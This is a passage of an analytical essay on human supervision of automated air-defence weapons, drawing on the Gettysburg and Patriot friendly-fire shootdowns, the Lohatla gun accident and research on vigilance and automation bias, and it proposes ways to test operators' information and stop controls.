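The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. It had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was passing 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 300 knots (about 155 metres per second). Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone or a Houthi missile. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

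The second jet was about five nautical miles (9 km) behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners and told his crewmate to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

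People decided to fire these missiles. Shukla identifies three who were involved: the captain, the tactical action officer (who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf), and the officer responsible for anti-air warfare. The crew announced by radio that the ship was engaging the track, and acted in what they thought was self-defence. The case therefore tests human judgement based on a faulty automated picture. It cannot show how well the same crew would have supervised a computer that launched by itself.

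### How the cruiser lost track of its own aircraft

Gettysburg had three automatic ways to recognise a friendly jet: Mode 5, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability. Each aircraft continually broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16. Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks. All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to Shukla.

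The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown, when the design standard was zero. In the last five hours, the IFF system failed and needed a reset five more times. Nobody reported this up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF.

Old replies sometimes stayed on the display. At other times Mode 5 replies did not appear, or the system failed to match them to the shared radar tracks, according to investigators quoted by TWZ. Link 16 was also unreliable. It had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and was down for nearly three hours that evening.

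At the same time, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage for it until shortly before they fired. The radar on the group's E-2D Hawkeye surveillance aircraft also had problems. In the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew track and fight targets, one shift was handing over to another. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new shift did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The display showed the returning jets as "unknown".

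Crew members also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times, but the strike group still had patrol fighters, refuelling aircraft and the Hawkeye in the air. In the earlier calculation, that belief is equivalent to setting the number of friendly flights to zero, which would mean that every alarm was real.

The crew could have used the flight plan to correct that belief without the IFF system, but they barely knew the plan. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other. Investigators found that members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return (quoted in The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of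 Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). When commanders switched some strike jets to air defence that night, the cruiser's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

The ship had also had little practice with the group, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. Longer exercises would probably have shown the crew what an aircraft's normal return to the carrier looked like, and might have exposed the IFF faults to people who could get them fixed.

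### Separate sensors and shared software

Months before the Navy published its findings, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that at least one operator on Gettysburg had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet, and that the crew then shut down a large part of the radar for the helicopter and lost track of the jet. When the radar picked it up again, he wrote, the crew identified it as an incoming missile.

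This could easily happen, because a system that loses an aircraft's track can also lose the aircraft's identity. The same aircraft then reappears as a new object with no history.

Eyer also blamed the Aegis program that handles identification. By his account, three kinds of message were getting stuck in it: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports, which identify an aircraft from its own radar emissions. One operator had recognised the jet from its emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but the report never got through. Eyer thought the operator might have prevented the shootdown by telling the captain aloud.

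If he is right, three methods that looked independent shared one point of failure. A radio reply, a position report and a radar emission come from different equipment on the aircraft, but a fault in one program on the ship could block all of them. To judge whether sources are independent, an assessor has to trace each one to the supervisor's screen.

Later evidence supports some of Eyer's account. Investigators cited defects in both the IFF system and the Link 16 position reports. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The public findings do not confirm the blocked electronic warfare report. Eyer also repeated a claim that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, but Shukla records that the strike and defending aircraft took off with working links. Eyer's explanation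 is well informed but provisional.

The software may also have disabled a safeguard. Eyer explains that the cruiser's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before firing and blocks the shot if it receives a correct reply. But if the reply gets stuck in the ship's own software, the system doesn't block the shot, and the crew see no reply, just as they would if the target were a missile.

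### What silence is worth when the equipment is failing

A short calculation shows how much damage an unannounced fault can do. Suppose a working IFF system misses a friendly aircraft's reply 1 time in 100, and a missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. A crew that first thought the two were equally likely can be 99% sure the object is a missile after getting no reply.

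Now suppose the system is down half the time. A friendly aircraft will fail to answer about half the time, so silence is only twice as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Starting from the same even odds, there is a 2 in 3 chance that the object is a missile and a 1 in 3 chance that it is friendly.

These numbers are illustrative, since eleven faults a day could mean minutes or hours of lost data. But two crews looking at the same blank display could reach very different conclusions, depending on whether they knew about the fault. The new shift on Gettysburg did not know about it, and investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

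The rules for firing made silence even more dangerous. Eyer writes that, with the group under attack, the defending ships had to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule works only if friendly aircraft can prove they are friendly. Once the ship's IFF became unreliable, the crew needed a different rule or another kind of proof, such as a voice check with the carrier before each shot.

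### The people who could have corrected the picture

Investigators concluded that watchstanders (the sailors and officers on duty) across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This conclusion can be reconciled with the faulty equipment if the group had the information but it did not reach the people who were about to fire.

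The carrier's approach controllers had already heard from the first jet. The officer who controlled the fighters was also on the carrier, but the cruiser was responsible for missile defence. Shukla sees this division as a central weakness, because safe shooting required close coordination between two ships that had rarely worked together. Eyer adds that at least one person on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not press the point hard enough to be heard above the other traffic.

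At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that an object the group had taken for a missile was marked with "blue tracks", which indicate friendly forces. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after that, the battle watch captain, the duty officer on the admiral's staff, gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

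An immediate order might not have saved the second jet. The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, and someone would have had to understand the warning and pass it on within that time. The rest of the five minutes still mattered, because the cruiser was tracking a third friendly aircraft and the cruiser's crew had no instruction not to fire on it.

The radio warning did not depend on the Aegis software, so it was the kind of independent evidence the crew lacked. But it came late, and the crew had to pick it out from everything else on a busy circuit. Independent information helps only if it reaches the person deciding before they have to decide. There was no "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

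Investigators still put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

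It is fair to hold the captain responsible for knowing that his IFF system kept failing, since he had days to demand repairs or stricter checks. The final decision is less convincing as the main failure, because by then he had a new shift, a display that labelled the jets "unknown" and a crew who thought no friendly aircraft were flying. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from its equipment and its lack of proficiency.

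### A checklist for the supervisor's information

An assessor can test what a supervisor sees before the system goes into use, preferably in drills with recorded data.

- What does the screen show besides the machine's conclusion? Replay a known mistake, such as a friendly jet labelled as a missile, alongside a correct alarm. If experienced operators cannot tell the two apart, they cannot check the machine, however long they have.
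- How old is each piece of information? Every position and identity should carry a visible time. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers five nautical miles in a minute, which was the distance between the two Super Hornets. A position for the first jet that was one minute old could therefore have appeared on top of the second.
- Does a failed sensor announce itself? Disconnect one during a drill without warning the crew, and time how long they take to notice. The display should distinguish "no reply" from "receiver not working", and a new shift should see current faults without relying on the old shift to mention them.
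- Who else can see the object, and by what route? Trace each source from its sensor to the screen and mark any equipment or software that it shares with the others. Then have someone outside the room report a mistake, and check that the warning reaches the person who can stop the shot within the decision window.

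## Checking who may stop the system and whether the stop works

A supervisor who spots a mistake in time can't reliably stop it without permission to intervene, a working control, and knowledge of what that control does in the system's current mode. Someone with the first two may still give the wrong order if they are mistaken about which mode the system is in.

A Patriot missile killed a U.S. Navy pilot over Iraq on 2 April 2003. The officer in charge of the Patriot battalion's engagements had the authority to prevent the launch, but meant only to prepare for a launch and mistakenly gave an order that caused one.

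### The standby procedure

After a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado on 23 March, commanders wanted an extra check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode. The computer could keep detecting, classifying and choosing targets at full speed, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

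In effect, this turned a veto mode into an approval mode, because nothing would fire if people did nothing. But the action that now counted as approval was a change in launcher status, which sounds like preparation. What it did depended on two other things:

| Firing mode | Does the computer have a target to engage? | Effect of returning launchers to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No | Nothing fires |
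| Semi-automatic | Yes | The system waits for a command to engage |
| Automatic | No | Nothing fires until the computer finds a target |
| Automatic | Yes | The first available launcher fires |

An officer is most likely to order the launchers made ready when a threat has just appeared. If the system is in automatic mode at that moment, the order fires a missile.

### The loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18

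Two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk that night, passing near Karbala in central Iraq. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of them. Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced towards Baghdad.

U.S. Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. Combining the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (a reformatted copy of an NBC News story) and Hawley's account gives this sequence:

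1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile, and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target.
3. Each report strengthened the others. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", in the summary's words.
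4. The tactical director, the officer running engagements at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had its target. Once the launchers were ready, two missiles launched.
6. White radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade them. They hit his jet in less than 10 seconds, according to his father, and killed him. The other F/A-18 returned safely.

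Hawley writes that the tactical director wanted only to prepare to engage. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what that meant for the launchers.

The Post's story, by contrast, reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The passage NBC quotes from the summary is closer to Hawley's version. In it, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two missiles launched. The summary also states that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it doesn't explain how. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if a procedure that was at most ten days old conflicted with older habits.

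The same order would have been safe in semi-automatic mode. If the console still worked as the 1990s manuals describe, the crew could also have pressed "engage hold" to block an automatic launch before readying the launchers, which would have given the director what they wanted. The standby procedure needed to include one of these steps, because otherwise readying the launchers removed the chance for a second look.

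### A misclassified jet or a false track

In one of his two accounts of what the radar detected, a 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Central Command likewise reported in its summary that both batteries detected the jet and mistook it for a missile.

In his 2017 account, the ballistic missile track came from electromagnetic interference between radars and did not correspond to any real object. The system fired at it with a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18, which was nearby.

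Both kinds of error occurred during the war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw tracks of missiles that did not exist and also saw friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The physicist Theodore Postol proposed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars in the same operating mode can generate a false track, a "ghost" that looks like a ballistic missile, when both are tracking one aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because its radar had helped to create the error.

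The false-track account is more detailed than Central Command's summary and, unlike the summary, explains how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. But Hawley published it fourteen years after the event, and the official summary contradicts it, so the question remains unsettled.

The answer affects which checks might have worked. If the system misclassified a real jet, an operator might have noticed that it was flying too slowly for a ballistic missile. If the track was false, it could have shown a missile's speed and path, and an IFF challenge would have received no reply because nothing was there to answer. The crew would also have had no reason to suspect that an interceptor fired at empty sky would hit an aircraft. On either account, the order to ready the launchers removed the last barrier to firing.

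### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board decided that enough evidence had been available at the time to terminate the engagement after the missiles launched. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what people learned only later.

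The flight time supports him. In under 10 seconds, the director would have had to notice that an order to prepare had launched two missiles, and to doubt a target that two batteries had just reported. Someone would also have had to choose "hold fire" over "cease fire", if the console still used those commands. If giving and carrying out the command took 4 seconds, the director had less than 6 seconds to understand the situation, less time than the volunteers in the motorway experiment needed just to learn where a few cars were.

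The board worked from classified material and may have known of some plain sign that the target was false. Even so, the better criticism of the director concerns the order, because an officer who controls launchers should know which mode they are in. That criticism also applies to the commanders who introduced the standby procedure, since they had days, not the seconds the director had, to work out what "ready" would do.

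Nobody seems to have acted on the recommendation. When Central Command released its summary, a spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Removing the authority to fire

The Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by withdrawing the units' authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that a battery could then fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically authorised the shot.

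There were good reasons for tighter control. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". An Air Force controller would probably also know more than the crew of an isolated battery about which friendly aircraft were nearby.

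The risk was that a ballistic missile might land before permission arrived. Calling a controller uses up some of the time available to decide. If that time is one minute, a controller who answers at once might still authorise a single shot in time, but a busy radio channel or several missiles at once would make that much harder. Hawley judged that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he puts down to luck, and the batteries did not fire again in that campaign. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

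American batteries had engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, killing three airmen. As a rough estimate, suppose the restriction had applied from the first day and no authorisation had ever arrived in time. The three airmen would have lived, but the nine missiles would have flown on towards their targets. The restriction would have caused more deaths than it prevented if those missiles had killed more than three people in total. Some would have fallen on empty ground, but a single hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more than three.

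The Army later tried moving the decision to fire to people with a better view of the battle. It added a Fire Coordination Center, modelled loosely on an Aegis ship's combat information centre, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, the centre would take over the decision from the two people in the battery's van. In a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, Hawley and his colleagues still found simulated friendly-fire shootdowns too often, along with dropped tracks and lost network connections. Moving authority up the chain of command helps only if the track data and warnings reach the new decision-maker in time.

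### The gun at Lohatla

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to use a stop control, whatever their authority. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

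Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to 2 kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, as was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line of guns.

Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament it lasted one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. One barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second. At that rate, eight shells would take just under a second and 15 to 20 would take about one and a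 half to two seconds. The figure of one-eighth of a second must be wrong, because that is enough time for only one or two shots.

Even two seconds is too short for a person to stop the harm. In the research on automated cars, drivers took longer than that on average to begin responding to an alarm. At Lohatla, the first shells reached the neighbouring gun almost at once, so a soldier who cut the power halfway through the burst would still have been too late to save some of the victims.

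The official inquiry into the Lohatla deaths found a mechanical cause. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection had broken between a selector lever for the hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Early reports had suggested that a computer was out of control. In IOL's *9 killed in army horror*, an army spokesman assumed a mechanical problem but also called the gun "computerised" and said it had opened fire uncontrollably.

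This finding comes from the minister's account, because the defence force withheld the board's full report. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes politicians pressing for its release, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* shows that they were still pressing under a later minister. The accident therefore provides good evidence about speed but little evidence about autonomous software.

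The gun's mode also determined which safeguard it had. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels within limits that people had set in advance. On the day of the accident the guns were in manual mode, so the crew aimed the barrels and clamped them in place. Richard Young, a defence contractor, told Engelbrecht that the evidence suggested the guns also lacked end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc and disconnect its power. Young was not part of the inquiry, and his charge of negligence conflicts with its finding. But he was right that this failure called for a barrier that does not depend on a person.

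Inspection could also have exposed the weakness. The board found sheared pins in ten of South Africa's 48 guns of this type. If those pins had already broken before the exercise, checking eight guns chosen at random would have had about an 87% chance of finding at least one:

chance of finding a broken pin = 1 − (ways to choose 8 of the 38 sound guns ÷ ways to choose 8 of all 48) ≈ 0.87

### Who takes the blame

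Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that operators who are supposed to control a machine often take the blame when it fails, even if they barely controlled it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through his own control stick what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed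 forward while the other pulled back.

The stall warning then stopped because the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots had authority over the aircraft and working controls, but the warnings made the correct action seem wrong.

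American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, the official approval of the autopilot as safe. Under those rules, the autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then causes the pilot to fail, only the pilot's failure is recorded. Similarly, if a weapon passes an official review because it has an override, any failure to use the override could look like the operator's fault.

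Elish does not claim that this happens after every accident. She contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to act.

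The Patriot case only partly fits Elish's argument. The board's proposed reprimand focused on the last few seconds, when the director had the least control. But the Defense Science Board criticised the system and its training, and the Air Force restricted the whole Patriot force. At Lohatla, the inquiry blamed a broken part and cleared the people. Elish's cases show how blame can move to an operator, but they can't show how often it does because they are selected examples.

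Others worry instead that talk of machines and systems lets commanders escape responsibility. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for almost any "autonomous" weapon, some human is plainly responsible for deciding to deploy it and for everything that follows. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of technologies, from artillery to precision missiles, that have put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. On this view, AI speeds up the trend without fundamentally changing the moral rules. A commander who cannot control each shot still chooses where the weapon operates, in which mode, and with what crew.

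These positions are compatible, because Elish objects to blaming the nearest operator for other people's decisions, and Wood identifies some of those people. In the F/A-18 case, commanders kept the system in automatic mode after it had killed two airmen. Earlier, developers and testers had assumed that operators would make up for the system's known errors in classifying tracks. Hawley found that nobody had verified this in testing. Coyle, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, suggested that the Pentagon had neglected IFF because it lacked the standing of big, expensive programmes.

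Wood's "everything" goes too far if it includes dangers that a commander could not reasonably have discovered. Hawley found that the people using Patriot had either not heard about the classification errors or had done little about them, and those two groups deserve different judgements. The fairest approach is to judge each person in the chain by how much time they had, what they knew, and what they had the authority to change, as an assessor would when judging an override. By that standard, most of the responsibility for White's death belongs to people who were not on duty that night.

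### Testing a stop control

A simple exercise might have exposed the flaw in the standby procedure within an afternoon. The system has two firing modes and two launcher statuses, and a target is either present or absent, which makes eight states. In each state, an operator can press any of the three stop buttons, order the launchers to ready or put them on standby, which makes 40 combinations. An assessor can ask the operators, and the officers who give them orders, to write down what will happen in each case, then run all 40 in a simulator. Every wrong prediction points to a label, a procedure or a piece of training that needs to change before anyone uses the system.

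The assessor should also time the whole route from a person's decision to the moment the machine stops, including any radio call. A console button that works in half a second is little use to an officer who needs 8 seconds to reach the person beside it. The slowest trials matter more than the average. Even after 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.

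A separate drill should test permission by giving evidence of a mistake to the most junior person who might plausibly notice it and seeing whether they can stop the system without asking anyone. The crew should then repeat the drill with the link to headquarters cut. Written authority is not enough, since the strike group's duty officer during the Gettysburg shootdown gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The drills should also include scenarios in which the attack is real, because a crew that stops every engagement will pass a test made up only of friendly aircraft.

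Finally, testers should check what happens when the system starts again. They should stop it while a target is still waiting to be engaged, then return the controls to their normal positions one at a time, repeating the test in different orders. If any step fires a missile without a new command to engage, the stop has only postponed the launch, and someone resetting the console later could fire the missile unintentionally.

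## Testing whether people notice and intervene

A crew with enough time, good information and a working stop button will still let a mistake through if nobody notices it or nobody doubts the computer. Psychologists have studied several reasons for this. People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes (vigilance loss). People also accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), lose track of what is happening around them (loss of situation awareness), and get worse at tasks they no longer practise (skill decay). These problems need different remedies, so a good test shows which ones a crew has.

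### Why people miss more as a watch goes on

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why airmen were missing German submarines on their aircraft's radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip.

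After the first half hour, people missed many more skips for the rest of the session. Those who took a 30-minute break at that point recovered completely. In one two-hour version, participants also waited for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when a call after an hour told them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a useful interruption, because urging people to be attentive did not help in itself. It also describes an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes greatly reduced the decline.

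Researchers have found a similar decline with displays more like a real console. In an experiment by the FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, 26 men and 26 women each spent two hours watching a simulated, highly automated air traffic display. It always showed 16 targets, and 10 times each half hour the text beside one of them changed. People took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

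Both tests were much busier than a missile crew's job. Mackworth's participants had something to report every 100 seconds on average. The coalition's roughly 60 Patriot batteries had 11 engagements in the 30 days of the 2003 war. If all of them stood watch around the clock, that is one engagement per battery about every 160 days. Even if alarms were a hundred times as common as engagements, a battery would have had an alarm only about every day and a half.

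A supervisor also has a harder event to detect. The console announces the missile, but the supervisor has to notice that the announcement is wrong. Two numbers describe how well they do this: the share of wrong engagements they stop, and the share of correct engagements they stop by mistake. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses both numbers to separate a person's ability to tell the two cases apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before acting (their threshold):

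sensitivity = z(share of wrong engagements stopped) − z(share of correct engagements stopped)

threshold = −½ × [z(share of wrong engagements stopped) + z(share of correct engagements stopped)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The invented figures below show a supervisor's performance at the start of a watch and three ways it might have declined two hours later.

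| | Wrong engagements stopped | Correct engagements stopped | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Wants more evidence before objecting | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Can't tell the cases apart as well | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pays no attention 22% of the time | 70% | 8% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A tester who recorded only the share of wrong engagements that the supervisor stopped would see it fall from 90% to 70% in every case and could not tell why. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same criticism of current vigilance research, much of which still relies on that single measure. The remedy depends on the cause. A supervisor who has become reluctant to object needs feedback or different instructions, one who can't tell the cases apart needs a better display or more training, and one whose attention lapses needs breaks.

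Researchers still disagree about which decline is most common. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues, which found that sensitivity fell in most conditions. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss comes from tasks that are too easy. If people already raise almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold can reduce only their correct detections, so their calculated sensitivity falls even though their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

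To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw names of other animals, which were easier to confuse with the targets. When the researchers compared the four-legged animals with only these confusable words, the threshold still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers have challenged their reasoning. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity loss shouldn't be rejected altogether, but they also report that when researchers reanalysed one large study with a better method, they found evidence for lapses of attention instead.

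The rise in threshold is better established. One possible explanation is that people respond about as often as they think the event occurs. They would start with too high an estimate and lower it as the watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate report strong support for this from an analysis of 30 published studies. If it applies to missile crews, operators who have never seen the computer misclassify a track will gradually stop objecting, even if they are neither tired nor lazy.

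### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias can lead a person to do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A supervisor can therefore fail to check the machine because they are working hard on other tasks.

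The largest experiment on this used a task much like an air-defence operator's. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, half of which was wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

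People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

Those rates measure how much people relied on the advice, but not how often they were wrong to, because the rates combine good and bad advice. Most participants could also hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so changing it isn't necessarily a bias.

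The follow-up study separated right AI advice from wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. The estimates rise to about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group when they cover only trials with wrong AI advice and are adjusted for practice scores and other differences.

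The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The two groups took the test three years apart, and only the cadets had chosen a military career.

Real crews may do worse than these cadets, because the experiment's adviser was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew whose missile computer has been right for months has far less reason to check it than the cadets had to check their adviser.

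People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this mistake was much more common than accepting wrong advice. The 45% figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include people who had already given the right answer, received AI advice that matched it and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But the cadets judged 1,180 of the easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or about 520 trials, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of the trials with advice.

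Better evidence of harmful distrust comes from combat. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Hawley adds that in a mass missile attack, operators who trust the automation too little may hold it back until the attack overwhelms them. A test that rewarded crews only for doubting the computer would encourage such distrust.

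### Losing the picture and losing the skill

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. People who control something directly gain much of this awareness as they work, because they see how the situation responds to each action. Someone who only monitors has to build it deliberately and may lack it when they need to act, like the drivers who had to take over from automated cars.

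Morrison, Kelly and colleagues found that even experienced U.S. Navy tactical officers periodically lost situation awareness during busy simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. The researchers concluded that the Navy's existing systems served these officers poorly. They responded by designing new displays, since the officers already had the experience that training is supposed to provide.

Skill decay takes months or years. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the 2003 war, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". This is the Army's own judgement, not an experimental result, and it may cover two problems. Officers who had served since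 1991 could have forgotten these skills, and a refresher course would help them. Many younger officers had probably never learned the skills and would need full training.

The same article describes a more basic failure of supervision. During the war, a Patriot crew left their battery on automatic while they took cover, so nobody was watching when it targeted an American F-16 that the radar had mistaken for an enemy.

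### The Patriot Vigilance project

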